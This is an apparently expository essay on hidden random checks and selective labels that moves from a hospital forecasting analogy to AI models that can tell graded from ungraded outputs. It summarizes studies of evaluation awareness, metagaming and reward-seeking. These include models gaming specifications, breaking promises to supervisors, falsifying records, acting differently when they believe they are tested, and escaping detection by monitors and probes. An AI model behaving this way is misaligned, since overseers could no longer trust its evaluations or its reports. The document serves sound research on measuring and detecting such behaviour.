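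Lakkaraju and colleagues, and later Kleinberg and colleagues, relied on courts assigning cases more or less at random to judges who differ in leniency. Their method, *contraction*, starts from a lenient judge's caseload. Suppose this judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, while a stricter judge releases 700 of another 1,000, and 105 of those 700 fail to appear. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 200 whom the algorithm rates as riskiest. The remaining 700 were all released, so their outcomes are known. If fewer than 105 of them failed to appear, the algorithm did better than the stricter judge while releasing as many people.

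This comparison requires the two caseloads to be alike, and the lenient judge must release enough defendants for the algorithm to choose among. The 100 defendants whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail under the comparison, so it never tests the algorithm on them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method a heuristic, and Rambachan and colleagues note that the method reports a single point from the range the data allow. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only a range when the judge knows more than the file contains. To get an exact answer, it assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the file and that every kind of case has some chance of release.

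That last requirement, called *overlap*, often fails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of offenders who are ineligible for bail. The same problem arises at the hospital if the nurse never visits patients in the countryside, because reweighting the city patients can't show how accurate the doctor's forecasts are there. The 2018 paper proposes filling some of these gaps by assuming that the kinds of cases experts consistently refuse would have gone badly. This is sensible if the experts are right, but if every nurse skips the countryside because the doctor's forecasts there look fine, their agreement adds no evidence that those forecasts are accurate.

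Random assignment can be more useful to the hospital than to the courts, because the hospital can arrange it. Suppose a coin toss assigns each patient to one of two nurses. The diligent nurse visits 90% of their assigned patients, and the other visits 10%. If 95% of the answers checked by the diligent nurse are right, the doctor's accuracy on that nurse's patients is between 85.5% and 95.5%. Because the coin toss made the two groups alike, the same range applies to the other nurse's patients. This holds only if the doctor doesn't know which nurse each patient has. Otherwise, the doctor could be careful with just the diligent nurse's patients, and the range for the other nurse's patients would go back to about 9.5–99.5%.

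### What 300 hidden checks can establish

Manski and Molinari concluded that better data would be preferable to stronger assumptions, and they urged random testing. The equivalent for forecasts is to secretly pick a random sample from the full list after the doctor has answered, and check those forecasts.

If the doctor's true error rate is e, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, 300 checks find no errors 4.9% of the time. So if the hospital makes 300 hidden checks and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of checks approximates this limit, so 1,000 checks without an error put the rate below 0.3%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

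The number of answers on the list hardly matters, because the lottery justifies treating the unchecked answers like the checked ones. Three hundred checks are about as informative for a million answers as for 10,000. Worst-case bounds, which don't rely on the lottery, would have required the hospital to check 99% of the answers.

The nurse still has to find the sampled patients, though. Suppose 15 of the 300 have moved away and the answers for the other 285 are all correct. If the 15 moved for reasons connected with their health, their answers could all be wrong, which would make the error rate in the sample 5%. A few missing cases can therefore outweigh the benefit of choosing the sample by lottery. In the replication contest where organizers scored 41 of 46 findings, the five without a result leave a gap of 11 percentage points between the lowest and highest possible error rates.

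An average can also hide a small group of bad answers. If the doctor is wrong about every patient in one village, and the village makes up 0.5% of the list, 300 random checks will include no one from that village 22% of the time. The hospital could draw a separate sample from any group it thinks the doctor might neglect.

Probability forecasts need more checks than yes-or-no answers, because an event given an honest 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. If an honest forecaster made 300 checked forecasts of 70%, the share that came true would normally fall within about five points of 70%. That is enough to catch a forecaster who believes 70% but reports 80%, though catching one who reports 72% would take about 4,000 checks.

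Above all, the result covers only answers given under the same belief about being checked. If the doctor thought each answer had a 10% chance of being checked, 300 clean checks show how the doctor answers at that rate. They don't show how the doctor would answer if the hospital cut the rate to 1%, or if the doctor came to think the checks had stopped.

### Comparing expected checks with hidden ones

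The hospital can measure how much the doctor's behaviour depends on expecting a check. It picks some patients at random and tells the doctor beforehand that the nurse will visit them. Once all the answers are in, it draws a hidden sample from the rest. The difference in accuracy between the two groups estimates the warning's effect. Choosing the announced patients at random is essential, because if they all lived in the city, a difference might only mean that city patients are easier to predict.

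Zou's comparison of air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days was of this kind, with satellites making the hidden checks.

Suppose the doctor is right about 95% of announced patients and 90% of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop in accuracy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no drop, the hospital needs about 435 checks in each group. It would then estimate the gap at five points, give or take about three and a half. If the hospital already knows the 95% figure precisely from years of announced visits, about 185 hidden checks are enough, provided the doctor and the patients haven't changed since. Smaller gaps take far more checks to detect, about 8,200 in each group for a drop from 95% to 94%.

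A hospital that makes hidden checks on 1% of its patients must wait for 43,500 answers to collect 435 hidden checks. It could collect them sooner by making fewer announced visits and more hidden checks, which also show how the doctor treats most patients. If the doctor is 95% accurate on announced visits and 90% accurate otherwise, and the hospital announces visits to 10% of patients, accuracy over all patients is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 90%, or 90.5%.

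Finding no gap is harder to interpret. The doctor may be equally careful with everyone, or may suspect that the hospital is also checking patients it didn't announce. In the second case the hidden checks deter carelessness, but the hospital can't learn from them what the doctor would do without them. To find that out, it would have to convince the doctor that some patients will never get a visit and then visit them anyway. Once the doctor heard about this, it would stop working, and the doctor would have less reason to believe anything the hospital announced.

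## Trained models that can tell which outputs are graded

The hospital can only pay the doctor for good forecasts, but a developer training an AI model can use the scores to change the forecaster itself. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces an output, a grader scores it, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model, or a program that compares forecasts with outcomes. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, so the model doesn't have to want one the way the doctor wants money.

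If the model can tell which outputs the grader will score, its good behaviour on those may not extend to the others. The argument runs as follows:

1. The developer computes reward only on graded outputs.
2. The model can tell graded outputs from ungraded ones.
3. Two versions of the model that differ only on ungraded outputs therefore earn the same reward.
4. So training doesn't choose between them.

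To put this in symbols, call a rule for turning inputs into outputs a *policy*, written π. Let q(x) be the frequency of input x, a(x) the chance that the grader scores the output, and S(π, x) the score that the policy expects if that happens. The average reward is

Σ q(x) · a(x) · S(π, x),

summed over all inputs. Wherever a(x) is zero, the policy's behaviour drops out of the sum. A policy that reports its belief on graded questions and 100% on all the others earns exactly as much as one that always reports its belief. The doctor who knew that the nurse never visited the countryside would misreport there only with some outside motive. A trained model doesn't need a motive, only a tendency that training never corrected.

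### Where the argument can fail

The first premise is true of reinforcement learning almost by definition, but developers also train models in other ways. They usually start with *pretraining*, which teaches the model to predict text, then use *supervised fine-tuning*, which teaches it to imitate examples of good answers. An informal update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from these two stages, not from reinforcement learning. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other developers' models or for later versions of Gemini. If it does, a model may already be honest on ungraded questions before reinforcement learning begins.

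Which outputs are graded can also change. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers monitor deployed models and turn some of the misbehaviour they catch into new tests. Developers could also train later models on records of ordinary use. For many inputs, a(x) may therefore be small but not zero.

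The third step holds exactly only if the model classifies every question correctly as graded or ungraded. Suppose it correctly classifies 80% of graded questions but misclassifies 20% of ungraded ones as graded. It answers honestly when it classifies a question as graded and otherwise exaggerates by 0.2. Under the quadratic score, each exaggeration on a graded question adds 0.04 to the expected loss, so the average added loss on graded questions is 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008. A model that exaggerated everywhere would add 0.04. Reward still favours honesty, but only a fifth as strongly. The developer sees the exaggeration on 20% of graded questions but not the exaggeration on 80% of ungraded ones.

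The last step is the most doubtful, because something else about training might favor one of the two policies even if reward does not. The same *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the model, produce both its graded and its ungraded outputs, so an adjustment that makes graded forecasts more honest will often do the same for ungraded ones. Uniform honesty also looks like the simpler policy. It needs only the rule of reporting what the model believes, while the alternative needs a way of recognizing grading and a second way of answering. If training tends to find simple solutions, honesty should extend to ungraded questions.

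This would be more reassuring if graders never made mistakes. Suppose 5% of the answers in a grader's key are wrong and the model can predict which. On one of these questions, the model assigns a 95% probability to Yes, but the answer in the key is No. An honest report scores about 0.10, and a report of 5% scores almost 1. Following the key therefore raises the average score across all questions by 0.045, which is more than the 0.04 a forecaster loses by exaggerating every report by 0.2.

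A model trained with this key does best by predicting what the grader will reward, which is also a single, simple rule. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) expect more training to make models more likely to discover this strategy, because it scores well on many kinds of task. Unlike honesty, this strategy gives the model no guidance on what to do when there is no grader.

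In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) provide evidence that training pushes models toward specification gaming, which means doing something that scores well but that nobody wanted. They compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first to reason, mainly through reinforcement learning. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Some of this increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to game them.

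One of the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues lets the model influence which of its outputs get graded. A customer service model is told to end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. They count it as gaming if the model leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones, which is a form of selective participation. Every leading model they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the eight settings, though developers have since replaced these models with newer ones.

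How much this matters for a forecaster depends on how its developer grades it. Scoring forecasts against election results leaves little room for predictable grading mistakes, but there is much more room for them when another model judges whether a forecast is well argued.

### How well models recognize tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. A model read each record and answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a real need or was an assessment. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

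Li and colleagues summarize the results with *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen test has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary record, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89.

The imaginary model above, which correctly classifies about 80% of graded questions and 80% of ungraded ones, would score 0.80. If the developer grades one question in ten, a question the model classifies as graded has a 31% chance of being graded, and one it classifies as ungraded has a 3% chance. These classifications are far from certain, but the check rate still differs about tenfold between the two groups.

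Asking a model whether a record is a test may itself make the model more likely to classify it as one. If this raises every score equally, the order of the records stays the same, and so does the AUROC, which is partly why Li and colleagues chose that measure. The models clearly lean toward classifying records as tests to some extent, because in one of the experiments they misclassified real coding sessions as tests about half the time. A model that often mistakes ordinary use for a test might behave well there too, for as long as it keeps making that mistake.

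For each of the three companies compared, the newest model tested scored highest. Anthropic's models rose from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. All three companies have since released newer models, which probably score higher still if the trend has continued. The figures are reliable only if models answer honestly when asked whether a record is a test. They also depend on public records of ordinary use, which may not resemble the requests a company receives.

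Testers can try to make a test harder to recognize by taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this leaves some clues in place. The models judged records written by Claude to be more like ordinary use than records written by GPT or Gemini, and the difference remained even when the last nine messages were replaced.

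A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and the older Opus 4.5 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An overseer who counted only unprompted remarks would conclude that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths, even though the rate of identifying tests when asked had more than tripled.

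Reading a model's internal activity might reveal what its reasoning leaves out. To find out, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The sign appeared on almost all questions from a multiple-choice exam but on only 5% of those from a benchmark of harmful requests, so the model seems to have responded mainly to whether a question looked like part of an exam. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, none of which used information about what the sign meant, and none could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

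Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, distinguished tests from ordinary use more successfully, but their results were also hard to connect with the models' answers. Their *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, separated test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best point in all six models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it had noticed the test, and the probe hardly predicted which answers would contain one. Test prompts also differ from users' prompts in subject and style, so the probe may partly be detecting those differences.

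In two models whose developers had published earlier versions, the probe already worked after pretraining. This weakens the argument from simplicity. If a model can tell tests from ordinary use before it receives any reward, it can learn to treat them differently without first having to learn to distinguish them.

### Reasoning about the grader

Before answering, many models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought*, which researchers can read. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word *metagaming* for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task as described. For example, a model is metagaming if it considers whether hidden tests will run later, even if no such tests exist.

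Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and rewarded the model for solving difficult tasks. They gave each version the same scenarios and used another model to identify metagaming in the chains of thought. On alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend, the share of cases in which o3's chain of thought mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks had been about alignment. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on tests of ability.

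In one scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer thinking alone doesn't explain the increase. The model also didn't become significantly better at sorting tests from real use when researchers asked it to, which suggests that it had become more inclined to think about tests rather than more able to recognize them. In one test, its remarks about evaluation became more common during training when the instructions said that a score above a certain threshold would stop it from being deployed, which gave it a reason to do badly. They did not become more common when a score *below* the threshold would stop deployment.

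The link between metagaming and misbehaviour is mixed. In several scenarios, misaligned actions were about as common at the end of this training as at the start, even though metagaming had increased. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the model at the end of this training with the released o3, which had since gone through safety training. In the test that gave the model a reason to do badly, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test where it could falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. They can't yet tell whether the model in this second test had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing about the grader.

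Metagaming that people can read is rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a separate sample. The two figures come from different models and can't be compared. Both are minimums, because they leave out anything a model considered but didn't write down.

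It can be hard to say what lies outside the task. Someone who asks for code that passes certain tests wants the model to think about those tests, and a forecaster ought to read the resolution criteria. A model can't always tell how much of this kind of thinking the task's writer intended. Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree that metagaming does no harm in itself. It matters more to an overseer whether the model would behave differently if it had other beliefs about the grader.

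### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested this in an experiment. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the experiment had to include cases where the grader rewards something else.

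Telling a model what the grader wants is unreliable, since a capable model may suspect a trick. Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of a model, each on a large set of invented articles, textbooks and other documents that treated certain facts as true. In the first copy's documents, graders preferred one way of writing code and the model's users preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. In other versions of the experiment, the grader disagreed with OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional EU law.

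Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, give the measure. If f is one of the coding styles, the *grader gap* is

(share of outputs using f when the grader prefers f) − (share using f when the grader prefers the opposite).

The other party disagrees with the grader in both cases. The gap is 100 points for a model that always sides with the grader and −100 for one that always sides with the other party. The reversal rules out the explanation that reading about f just made the model more likely to use it, because that would raise both shares and leave the difference the same.

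They applied the method to versions of o3 from the training run that came before safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little, so training hadn't simply made the model more responsive to authority.

Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. In one copy's documents the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other's these were reversed. This table shows how often the model broke its promise:

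| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so most of the difference came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises much less common. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty itself reduced broken promises, regardless of which party wanted honesty.

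Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward, which raised its grader gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5, which took up cheating less strongly under similar training. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the favoured party each time.

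This is stronger evidence than a chain of thought, because the experimenters changed the belief and the behaviour changed with it. Reading the chain of thought would also have missed some cases. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of cases but did what the grader would reward in 39–42%.

But the documents changed only what the model believed the grader rewards. The argument about ungraded outputs also needs the model's behavior to depend on whether it believes there is a grader. Højmark and colleagues think it would, since a model that follows the grader has nothing to follow when there isn't one. Their experiments didn't test this, and the o3 versions they used had not yet had the safety training that a released model gets.

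Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's results on newer models. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this sometimes affected its behavior. The paper describes this as awareness of graders, not reward-seeking.

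### Penalizing written reasoning

Developers could penalize models for reasoning about graders, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against the chain of thought, or against probes of internal activity, may make a model better at avoiding detection. A developer who then saw less of this reasoning would need some other trusted measure to tell whether the model had stopped or had just become harder to catch. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are therefore using what current models still write about graders to test other ways of detecting such reasoning.

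A model's written reasoning is most useful to overseers when nobody grades it. Once the reasoning affects the reward, it becomes another graded output, and training makes penalized reasoning less likely even if the model has no concept of a grader.

### Habits or the pursuit of reward

Researchers and users disagree about what models learn from rewards. A model might learn habits that once earned reward and repeat them even when they no longer do. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always skips difficult software tests without ever reasoning about reward. Alternatively, a model might learn to pursue reward flexibly by working out what the current grader rewards. New evidence about the grader should change the behaviour of a model that pursues reward, but not that of a model with a habit.

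Everyday experience offers some evidence that models act out of habit rather than to please a grader. Many models have irritating turns of phrase that probably once pleased a grader, and they often keep using them even after a user objects and the model agrees. A model that was trying to please its audience would stop. A model that treated every request as an exam would also waste a lot of effort looking for answer keys that don't exist, but when people ask for advice on designing software, models mostly just give it.

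Habit alone doesn't easily explain the contrastive study, because late versions of o3 behaved very differently when only their beliefs about the grader and other parties had changed. Everyday experience may also be a biased sample. Someone who discusses each step with a model will see less cheating than someone who leaves it to work alone for hours on raising a score, and the second situation is much more like training.

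Both sides could be right about different situations. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat a model may rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users, but on tasks that resemble its training it may reason explicitly about graders. They treat reward-seeking as a tendency that a model shows on certain inputs. On this view, the promise-breaking in tests is compatible with the scarcity of metagaming in ordinary use, because the model has learned when pursuing a grade is likely to be rewarded.

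A model that can distinguish graded from ungraded outputs may behave better when it isn't being graded. For example, it might give the answers a flawed grader rewards during training, but answer ordinary users honestly. The developer can't tell from the graded outputs whether the ungraded behaviour is better or worse.

A model that exaggerates out of habit is easier to catch than one that adapts to the grader, because it will exaggerate on graded questions too, and even an announced check will find it. To catch a model that adapts, the developer needs checks that the model can't recognize, such as a hidden random sample of ordinary use.

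### Predicting which forecasts will resolve

Recognizing a test is different from predicting which forecasts will resolve. A model in a forecasting tournament may know it is being tested without knowing which 5% of its answers the organizers will check. If an ordinary user asks it about Friday's share price, it may expect to be proved right or wrong on Friday without suspecting a test.

In some cases, the wording of a question is enough to predict whether it will resolve. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of which name a date and a public source that will settle them. The other half are about matters such as what would have happened if a war had gone differently. The organizers check 100 answers, all from the first half. A model that notices only whether a question names a date and a source can rank the questions by their chance of a check with an AUROC of

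(500 × 1 + 400 × ½) / 900 = 0.78.

Of the 900 unchecked questions, 500 look less likely to be checked than the questions that were checked, and the other 400 look equally likely. Separating the questions this well takes almost no ability, and it is within the range that Li and colleagues found for recognizing tests. If the organizers choose by lottery after the model has answered, neither it nor a much more capable model can do better than chance at telling which of the 500 questions with a date and a source will be checked.

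Li and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests, Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often models reason about grading, and Højmark and colleagues measured how far models follow what they believe a grader rewards. None of them asked models to predict which forecasts would resolve. Backtests don't measure that ability either, because their questions have already resolved, and the fact that a question has resolved can reveal its answer.

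A model's ability to tell which of its forecasts will be checked would be fairly easy to measure. With each forecast, the model could state the probability that anyone will check it. Once the checks are complete, the organizers could compute the AUROC of those probabilities, which measures how well they separate checked forecasts from unchecked ones. They should do this separately for each group of similarly worded questions, because otherwise a high AUROC might mean only that the model can spot a date in the question.

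It is harder to find out whether a model forecasts less carefully when it expects no check. The organizers could announce some checks at random and compare the model's forecasts on those questions with its forecasts on questions they check secretly, as the hospital could with the doctor. But the model might not believe the announcement.

The contrastive method could avoid this problem. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which tournament organizers check only questions about elections, and another on documents in which they check only questions about share prices. Both copies would then answer the same questions on both subjects, and the researchers would score all the answers. If each copy did better on the subject checked in its training documents, the questions couldn't explain the difference, because both copies had answered the same ones.
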